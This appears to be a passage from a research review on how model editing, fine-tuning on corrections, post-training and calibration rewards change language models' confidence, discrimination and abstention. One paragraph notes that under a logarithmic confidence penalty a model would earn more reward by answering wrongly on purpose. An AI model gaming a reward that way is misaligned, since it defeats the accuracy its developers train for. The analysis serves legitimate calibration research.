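Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time with a gently tuned version of LoRA and in batches of 100 with MEMIT, and measured the same margins before and after. Anand kept only the test questions that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly in three different formats, which left 174 of 500. The results below include accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The spread is the standard deviation of the margins for plain false claims relative to the unedited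 model. A higher AURC means that confidence predicts errors less well.

| | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins | Change in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise, matched in size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.98 | +0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.64 | +0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.62 | +0.102 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged and reduced the spread of margins by 36%. The rise in AURC means that the order of the margins also changed; if it hadn't, the smaller spread would have done no harm. Among the quarter of choices with the largest margins, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, about three times the overall increase. A system that acted only on the model's most confident choices would therefore lose more accuracy than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

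The two editors moved the model in opposite directions. After gentle LoRA, it relied more on memory, with a median margin shift of −8.47. After MEMIT, it more readily accepted what it was told, with a median shift of +1.69. AURC rose by about the same amount with both. The experiment therefore supports the claim that editing reduces discrimination, but not that it makes a model generally more cautious or more confident.

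Anand ran several controls to test whether any change to the weights would have the same effect. Running the whole procedure without edits reproduced the original results exactly. Random noise in the same layers, matched in size to the LoRA update, barely changed AURC. Anand then increased the noise in five steps. The strongest noise cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but raised AURC by only 0.088, less than either editor did.

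Anand left a more aggressive LoRA setting out of the main findings because of a control. The setting halved the spread of margins after only 100 edits, but training each edit towards the answer for a different fact produced almost the same reduction. The effect therefore came from the training procedure and had little to do with the content of the edits.

MEMIT changed five weight matrices in different layers, and Anand tested the changes separately. Each change alone had almost no effect on the spread, but removing any one from the full set restored about half of the lost spread. The five separate effects add up to a reduction of about 3%, whereas all five changes made together reduced the spread by 38%. Adding up small side effects, as in the overlap calculation for ROME, can therefore greatly underestimate the total when edits change several layers.

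Editing also made the model's ordinary answers less accurate. Anand built a small collection of documents and gave the model three with each question, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, since few real searches return so much conflicting material.

The LoRA result is weaker evidence than its unchanged MMLU score suggests. Perplexity on ordinary text tripled, from 9.8 to 29.0, so the model had changed in ways that MMLU didn't detect. The strongest noise raised perplexity to a similar level, 26.0, and raised AURC by 0.088. Gentle LoRA raised AURC by about a fifth more than that noise did, whereas Anand's comparison with noise matched in size gives a factor of twenty. The MMLU scores are also all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions,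 too few to detect a change of about a point with confidence. MEMIT is better evidence that general damage isn't the explanation, because its perplexity rose only to 11.5, although it lost two points on MMLU.

Anand repeated the LoRA test in several ways. AURC rose by 0.118 when the test questions shared neither subjects nor types of fact with the edits, by 0.135 on reworded questions, and by 0.074 on another dataset, ZsRE, though that test had only 66 questions. Three runs on a second model, Mistral-7B, differed only in the order of the edits and gave increases of 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Even the smallest of these increases is more than ten times the largest increase from matched noise, but the size of the effect on Mistral-7B is very uncertain.

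Some combinations of editing method and model failed altogether. MEMIT reduced Mistral to chance accuracy on MMLU, and AlphaEdit did the same to Qwen in two of three runs, even though edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

### Did general confidence change?

Anand's main measure applies when a passage competes with the model's memory. When the passage agreed with the model's memory, MEMIT's effect was not clearly different from that of noise that did similar damage to the model. The experiment therefore does not show whether discrimination also gets worse on questions without a passage.

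An appendix table gives some evidence about plain questions. It lists each edited model's expected calibration error, presumably on the MMLU questions. The error was 0.296 before editing, 0.299 after 1,000 gentle LoRA edits, and between 0.311 and 0.340 after 1,000 MEMIT edits, depending on their order. The LoRA value is well within the range that matched noise alone produced, 0.286 to 0.313.

If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding calibration error to accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence. That estimate is 92.4% before editing, 92.6% after gentle LoRA, and 91.3% to 92.6% after MEMIT. On that assumption, a thousand edits with either method hardly changed how confident the model was on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and MEMIT's higher calibration error would come from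 lower accuracy. The same table shows lower calibration error, between 0.249 and 0.272, after 1,000 edits with the aggressive LoRA setting. On the same assumption, average confidence fell to between 85% and 90%, which would count as caution, but perplexity had risen to between 33 and 40.

Training on false documents has also affected how a model represents unrelated truths. In one experiment, Llama 3 was trained further on 40,000 to 80,000 generated documents that treated a single false claim as true. The false claims tested were about how to bake a cake, the discovery of a dwarf planet, and whether the results of calculations depend on location. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, then estimated the probability that the model treated each of 40 plain statements as true.

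In the 8-billion-weight model, true statements had an average probe score of 0.90 before training and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After training on the false documents, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67, depending on the claim, almost entirely because true statements scored lower. The gap was 0.88 after training on neutral dialogues and 0.89 after training on truthful assistant answers. But training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, more than the false baking instructions did. So the effect doesn't require false training data, and a large change of subject matter may be enough. The probe also measures something inside the model that may not match its token probabilities or stated confidence.

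### The objection from counterfactual edits

The main objection to this view is that most of its evidence comes from adding falsehoods to models. Hasegawa and colleagues used false new answers throughout. Halevy and colleagues changed true facts about people to false ones, and Anand took the main set of edits from CounterFact. A developer who corrects a thousand errors wants to make the model more accurate, but these experiments make it less accurate, so they may measure the effect of adding a thousand errors instead.

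A false answer clashes with other things the model has learned, and it may also start from a lower probability than a true one. If a model's top answer for Australia's capital is Sydney but it gives Canberra a 30% probability, correcting the answer to Canberra requires a much smaller change than editing it to Oslo, and smaller changes should have smaller side effects.

The formulas for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't depend on whether the new answer is true. If a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, it may assign as little to the true answer as to another false one, and correcting the error may require as large a change as inserting a falsehood.

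Qiu and colleagues describe a problem that would affect true edits as well. When a question has several plausible answers, an edit that maximises the probability of one suppresses the rest. For example, a doctor might consider three diagnoses reasonable for the same symptoms, and an edit towards the most likely one would make the model too sure of it. If the edit generalises to similar cases, as developers usually want, the model becomes overconfident about those too. The argument applies less to questions with a single right answer, such as those about capitals and birthplaces.

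Gu and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison, because one of their datasets contains true facts added to Wikidata, a public database, after July 2022, and another contains counterfactual facts. The table shows how much uncertainty grew, as a range across editing methods.

| Model | True recent facts | Counterfactual facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12–22% | 43–86% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12–17% | 49–53% |
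| Llama 3 | 49–87% | 16–50% |

In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, false edits increased the variation in answers several times as much as true edits did, consistent with the objection. In Llama 3, true edits had the larger effect with all seven methods tested. Whether an edit is true appears to matter, but the direction of the difference varies between models. Uncertainty grew even when the new fact was true.

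Adding a recent fact is still different from correcting an error, because the model may have had no answer before the edit, or may already have had the right one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that Llama 2 scored 47% on a widely used set of recent Wikidata facts before any editing. Many such "corrections" therefore don't replace a wrong answer.

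To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from confirmed errors. They turned Wikidata entries into questions, put them to three models, and kept the questions each model got wrong. They then sampled about 2,000 errors per model and tried to correct them with seven editing methods. One form of fine-tuning that scored nearly 100% on older datasets corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral.

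Side effects were large even though the new answers were true. For example, after correcting a model's answer about OpenAI's chief scientist, Huang and colleagues would ask who the company's chief executive is and check whether that answer had changed. With five of the seven methods, Llama 3 and Mistral kept fewer than 40% of their answers to such questions. True corrections can therefore change a model's answers to other questions about the same subject. But the researchers counted any changed answer as a side effect, whether or not the original was right, and a model may easily switch between answers it was never sure of.

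The benchmark doesn't measure calibration. Its nearest equivalent is a test of whether a model keeps its corrected answer when a user insists, for up to ten rounds, that the answer is wrong. Llama 2 quickly abandoned the corrected answer whichever editing method was used. Llama 3 and Mistral mostly kept it after ROME and MEMIT edits, but abandoned it more often when the correction was in the prompt or in a separate memory. Because the test covers only the corrected fact, it can't show whether the model became more or less confident about other facts.

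Other researchers have also assembled true edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tests edits on questions that a chat version of Llama 2 had answered incorrectly, drawn from three standard question-answering datasets. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) collects real changes between successive copies of Wikidata and pairs each with a similar question whose answer should stay the same. Both check whether edits leave other answers unchanged. Applying Anand's measurements to edits like these, and to edits that insert false answers to the same questions, would separate the effect of editing from the effect of adding errors.

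## The view that training on right answers makes a model surer of everything

A developer with thousands of errors to fix would normally fine-tune the model on the questions it missed, paired with the right answers. On this view, that training makes the model more confident in general, even about questions it cannot answer.

The argument starts from the training loss. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, fine-tuning lowers

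$$-\log p(y\mid x)$$

The loss is 1.2 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, 0.5 at a probability of 0.6, and 0.01 at 0.99. Once the probability passes 0.5, the right answer must be the model's top choice, so the error is gone. But the loss can still fall, so further training keeps raising the probability, and the model tends to become confident in the corrected answer.

The argument also relies on a set of corrections containing only questions with definite answers, and no examples of the model declining to answer. A model could fit such examples by learning each fact separately, but it could also fit them partly by learning their shared pattern, that a direct answer follows every question. It would then answer directly, and with high probability, even when it doesn't know the answer. Corrections might encourage this more than other examples do, because they all concern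 questions that the model's existing knowledge led it to answer wrongly.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that confidence gained on the training examples spreads to other questions. A model might learn only the listed answers. A direct test would train a model only on right answers to questions it had missed, then compare its confidence on unrelated questions before and after training. None of the experiments below runs exactly this test. One trains on missed questions but measures accuracy, not confidence, others use invented facts, and the largest effects come from training much broader than any set of corrections.

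### Training on facts the model did not know

The argument goes back to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which identified overfitting to the fine-tuning examples as a major source of hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. Examples unfamiliar to the model made the problem worse. This finding is about wrong answers, and linking it to confidence requires a further inference.

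Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, followed it up with training data that closely resembled a set of true corrections. They asked a model about facts about places, wording each question in many ways, sampled ten answers to each wording, and sorted the facts by how often the model got them right. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 1,920 facts from each group. The table shows how two copies of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) did on facts the original model had known well.

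| Training facts | Accuracy on well-known facts, same topics | Accuracy on well-known facts, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Never answered correctly before | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Usually answered correctly before | 93.2% | 88.4% |

After learning 1,920 true answers to questions it had missed, the model was therefore about eight points less accurate on well-known facts from other topics than after practising answers it already knew. If it remained as sure of those facts as before, it became overconfident. Ye and colleagues did not measure confidence, but they did measure how far training moved the model's token probabilities on well-known facts from the training topics. This distance rose sharply with larger training sets, especially sets of poorly known facts, but it does not show whether the model became more or less sure of the well-known ones.

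In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two chat models that reliably admitted ignorance about unfamiliar subjects and fine-tuned them on new facts, either invented or taken from news reports published after the models' original training. They then asked questions that neither the original training nor the fine-tuning could help answer. When fine-tuning updated all the weights, human judges found no appropriate admissions of ignorance from either model, whichever set of facts it had learned. Fine-tuning with LoRA instead preserved at most 15%.

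In one example, the question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The right answer is Pope Francis, but the original Llama 3 acknowledged that it had no information about the event. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, one version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy" and another "Ringo Starr's."

These replies are also much shorter than the original one, so the models may have learned to reply with a bare answer without becoming any surer that it was right. Shen and colleagues did not measure token probability or stated confidence, but they did find a change inside Llama 3. Before training, a plot of its final-layer activations clearly separated familiar facts from invented ones. After full fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, familiar facts overlapped with a different invented set that the model had never seen. This suggests that more than the style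 of reply changed, although such a plot shows only a few of the thousands of dimensions in which activations can differ.

The remedy that Shen and colleagues propose is evidence for the premise about missing abstentions. SEAT trains only a random subset of the weights and adds a penalty to the loss. It makes a copy $\tilde{x}$ of each training example with an invented name in place of the subject's, and penalises the new model for answering the copy differently from the original model:

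$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{original}}(y\mid\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(y\mid\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The KL term measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. With SEAT, the models learned the new facts almost perfectly and still abstained on 95% to 100% of the test questions, so a model can learn new answers without losing its tendency to abstain. The original model presumably abstains when a question names an invented person, so the penalty supplies the abstentions that the training set lacks.

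For stated confidence, the closest evidence comes from Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

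$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Brier score, where lower is better, by 14.7 points out of 100. But accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 points, which could explain most of the rise. A model that always states 90% confidence scores 1 point for a right answer and 81 for a wrong one, so losing 13.9 points of accuracy would raise its Brier score by 11.1 points even if its confidence didn't change.

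A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that the model's confidence changed. Prashant and colleagues also trained the model with FINCH, their own method, which takes smaller steps when the loss is high. Accuracy on TruthfulQA then fell by only 2.6 points. If confidence had stayed the same, that drop could explain at most about 2.6 points of the rise in the Brier score, but the score rose by 9.1. So the model's stated confidence probably changed on questions unrelated to the invented authors. The Brier score doesn't show whether the model became surer of its wrong answers or less sure of its right ones.

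### How confidence moves during fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks the direction of change more closely. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning on a task, using six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and twelve measures of confidence, for 216 combinations. The paper calls its main score "calibration", but the score measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. A score of 1 means the ranking is as good as possible, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

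Discrimination got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 43 were declines and 47 were improvements. The score could also drop by as much as 0.29 from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, so two researchers who stopped training an epoch apart could reach opposite conclusions.

Average token probability tended to rise, often on outputs that had not improved. But from one epoch to the next, it rose for only 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task, and for Llama 3.1 it rose for 53% on all three tasks. Other measures of confidence moved the opposite way. When confidence was measured by agreement between several outputs generated with random parts of the network switched off, fine-tuning more often produced underconfidence.

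These tests mostly used the task the model had just trained on, so they don't directly measure confidence about facts the training left alone. But in reading comprehension and mathematics, confidence was slightly higher on questions that resembled the training examples. If that pattern holds more widely, training on right answers makes a model surer of similar material, and the effect should shrink as the material becomes less similar to the corrected facts.

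### From base model to chatbot

Researchers find much larger effects when they compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chatbot developers make from it. The later training, called post-training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning on checked answers often comes last.

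*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the answer's average token probability was at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

The increase is partly because post-trained models give two to four times as many answers at that level, counting both right and wrong ones. The proportion that are wrong is more informative. It was 3% to 4% for base models' answers at 95% confidence or above, which is about what good calibration requires, and 11% to 26% for post-trained models' answers. Disagreement between several sampled answers also separated right from wrong answers less well after post-training, with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models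 but only 0.51, barely above chance, in post-trained ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested each stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1. The last column is calculated from their percentages of confident right and wrong answers.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of all answers that are confident | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
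| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on checked answers | 852 | 28.5% | 13.5% |

Every training stage made the model more confident and its confidence less reliable. The supervised stage is the most relevant to this view because, like corrections, it trains the model on good answers, and confident errors quadrupled during that stage. But it used about 940,000 examples of many kinds, so it is a poor guide to what a few thousand corrections would do.

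The tables in the paper all show an increase, but the exact multiples are uncertain because the tables give different counts. One lists 1,768 confident errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B, and another lists 924.

Some of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models plain questions without these markers, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as frequent as in the base models. They conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this for every model. Without the chat format, about half of the increase remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen and 15% in Llama 3.

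In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the same comparison with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and found that the chat format mattered much less. Across six models, post-training raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error and 1.1 of accuracy. Calibration error rose from 6 to 42 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model, but only from 6 to 11 in the largest Llama 3.1 model.

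Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Fine-tuning on right answers might contribute to this, because every example puts a right answer in the assistant's turn. But they tested only models that had finished post-training, so the results don't show which stage produces the difference, or whether base models show it.

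### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning on checked answers gives the clearest rise in average confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B's confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and became almost uniform, with its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of expected calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was getting more answers right. The model was trained on mathematics problems and tested on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

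The paper offers a theoretical reason. If a right response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of the right responses, which form the set $\mathcal{Y}^{+}$:

$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^{+}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

The paper concludes that training without a term to keep responses varied leads a model to give a single right response a probability of 1. That earns the maximum reward, but so does splitting the probability evenly between two right responses. Every solution that earns the maximum gives wrong responses a probability of 0, so a perfectly trained model would have no doubt left on its training questions.

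According to the paper, this extends to new questions because a model's probabilities change smoothly when a question changes slightly, while the right answer can change abruptly. Replacing one number in a mathematics problem may change the solution, but a nearly certain model will stay nearly certain. This explains overconfidence on questions similar to the training problems, but it gives no reason to expect more confidence on unrelated subjects, such as film directors.

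Abstention falls across a wider range of subjects. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, for reasons such as missing details, a false premise or the lack of a known answer. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their training.

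They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. Allowing both models more reasoning before the answer improved accuracy but generally left abstention unchanged or made it rarer. An instruction describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often. So part of the loss seems to come from models answering despite the doubt they express. The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a weak guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

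Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 stages, so their results can be compared with the confident errors in the table above. Reinforcement learning reduced abstention, as this view predicts. But supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased it for most kinds of unanswerable question, even though the model became surer of the answers it gave and its confident errors rose almost tenfold during those two stages.

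The exception was questions with missing details, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of this kind. If so, how often a model abstains depends on whether its training examples include abstentions, and corrections normally include none.

### The case that supervised training improves calibration

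*Know When You're Wrong* disputes the claim that training on right answers causes overconfidence. It argues that supervised training naturally produces good calibration, and that training on rewards or preferences destroys it.

The reasoning starts from the same loss as the argument for this view. Suppose a training set contains a hundred questions that the model can't tell apart, and the right answer is A for seventy of them and B for thirty. If the model gives A a probability of $p$ every time, the total loss is

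$$-70\log p-30\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p=0.7$. A higher probability lowers the loss on the seventy examples where A is right, but raises it by more on the other thirty. A model trained only on right answers therefore learns to be 70% confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time. Training with a reward of 1 for each right answer doesn't have this effect, because the model gets the most reward by always answering A.

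The experiments support the first half of this claim. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B already trained with reinforcement learning and continued its training in three ways on the same seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
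| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training also made confidence more finely graded. In one application, the model looks up background text whenever its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. Before supervised training, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions needing a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1. Afterwards, the share ranged from under 2% to more than 80%.

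This experiment gives weaker support to the second half of the claim. Neither reinforcement learning nor DPO raised calibration error. The model was overconfident before training and remained so with either method.

The results also don't show how corrections would affect facts that weren't corrected. The researchers tested the model on the same seven tasks they had trained it on. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, it trained on correct answers it had produced itself, so it was practising what it could already do. The training set also included yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer was correct. Presumably the right reply was sometimes no, so the model would have had direct practice in recognising errors, which a plain set of corrections doesn't provide.

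### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in whether the model already knew the answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, training on the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. The model could already solve most of these problems, so the unfamiliar wording and reasoning in the dataset's solutions may have been enough to lower its accuracy. Ye and colleagues found a similar contrast for facts.

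Correcting an error may resemble practice if the model already assigned the right answer a fair probability. If that probability was near zero, the correction is closer to training on the invented facts that Shen and colleagues used.

The number of epochs also matters. The loss is lowest at 70% only as long as the model can't tell the hundred questions apart. With enough passes through the data, it can memorise each answer separately, and then the loss keeps falling as every probability approaches 1. Developers who correct specific errors usually want this memorisation, so the argument for good calibration applies least to the corrected facts. Repetition can also affect other questions. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral with DPO, confident errors on their factual questions rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. That was preference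 training, and training on corrections might have a different effect.

Results for the same model can also depend on how confidence is measured. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reports that post-training made Google's Flan-PaLM much more accurate but worsened both calibration and discrimination when confidence was measured by token probability. Measuring it by agreement between sampled answers partly removed the problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that several chat models stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was also worse after post-training.

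The amount and variety of training may matter most. Anand's experiment with a thousand LoRA edits is much closer in scale to a set of corrections than post-training is. Like post-training, it trained the model on definite answers with no abstentions, but the model's estimated average confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions hardly moved from about 92%. That result is limited evidence about corrections, because most of the edits were false and a model that starts at about 92% has little room to become surer. Still, the large rises in confidence all come from broad post-training or long runs of reinforcement learning, and no experiment has yet found one after a limited set of true corrections.

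## The view that general caution can be taught

On this view, developers can change a model's general confidence by training for it directly. A correction teaches the model one right answer, and any change in its confidence in other answers is a side effect. Direct training instead uses the model's errors to teach it how sure it should have been. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a correction trains it to answer "Canberra". The methods below might train it to answer "Sydney" with 35% confidence, or to reply "I don't know".

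This view has the most direct evidence of the four, because researchers have measured models' confidence and abstention on subjects left out of training. The effects on those subjects are usually smaller than on the training subjects, and most of the methods are not designed to correct the errors themselves.

### Errors as labels for confidence

Steyvers and colleagues built their training targets from the model's own repeated answers. They put each question to the model ten times and took the most frequent answer as the target answer, even if it was wrong. The share of the ten samples that agreed with it is the consistency score, $s$. They then worked out how often answers with that score were right across the whole dataset, $a(s)$, and used the result as the target confidence, plus a little random noise:

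$$\hat c = a(s)+\varepsilon,\qquad -0.05\le\varepsilon\le 0.05$$

On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, an answer that appears in eight samples out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. The model then trains on a reply that gives this answer with a confidence of about 0.35. Each error lowers $a(s)$, the accuracy of answers with that consistency, and so lowers the target confidence for every question with the same consistency, including those the model got right. The training data never presents the error as a mistake to fix.

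Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in this way on MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions from the same three sets, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. Accuracy changed by 0.01, which was not statistically significant, so the rise in AUROC did not come from better answers. In mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The starting error was so large at least partly because the researchers had made the test sets harder by removing many questions on which all ten samples agreed.

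The gains were much smaller on subjects outside the training data.

| New subject | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

On average, calibration error fell by 0.03 and AUROC rose by 0.05. Discrimination improved on all three subjects, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Training on deliberately hard questions may have made the model too cautious for a test on which it had been fairly well calibrated.

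The training also did not carry over to a different way of expressing confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed the model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to state its confidence as a number did not improve these comparisons, and training it on comparisons did not improve the numbers. If both tasks drew on a single sense of confidence, training on one should have helped the other. Training on both did better than training on numbers alone. In medicine, it raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 and lowered calibration error from 0.18 to 0.15. In Llama, however, joint training made the comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

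In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw consistency score instead of how often answers with that score were correct. Discrimination was about the same, but calibration error was 0.27 higher because the model's answers were more consistent than accurate. The model's consistency therefore determined which answers it doubted, and the record of errors determined how cautious it became overall.

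In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train models to hedge without using a record of their errors. They sample ten answers to each question, estimate how many agree with a given answer, and add a matching hedge. An answer that agrees with half the samples becomes "possible", and one that agrees with 85% becomes "very likely". They then fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. Their measure of faithfulness is 1 when hedges match the model's consistency and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training on one set of factual questions raised the score from 0.52 to 0.78, and the score reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

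This changes how a model expresses confidence in general, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, it learns to call that answer certain. Preventing this requires knowing which answers were wrong.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward instead of writing out target confidences. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

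$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

The first term rewards accuracy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers. The second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The squared difference is zero only when $q=p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for a stated confidence of 0.5 and 0.40 for 1. The highest average reward, $p^2$, increases with $p$, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

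Not every penalty for bad confidence has this last property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by failing on purpose. The RLCR reward avoids this, but *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that it gives 0 to both right and wrong answers when the model reports zero confidence. This overlap may make learning sensitive to the mix of training data, so the paper also tests a reward that always scores right answers higher than wrong ones.

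Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLCR |
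|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With RLCR, the model gained nearly as much accuracy on HotpotQA as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its confidence became more reliable on subjects it had not trained on. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also rose, so the model had not just become more cautious.

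Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from prompting the RLCR model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, its calibration error on the other sets fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even without the analysis.

RLCR also helped when Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Showing the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR lowered the error further, to 0.18, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training subject is often still high, and that models may still assign high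 confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

### Whether training exposes a signal already present

If a model already has an internal signal that separates its good answers from its bad ones, training may only have to connect that signal to the confidence the model states. This would explain why a few thousand examples can change stated confidence on subjects the examples don't cover.

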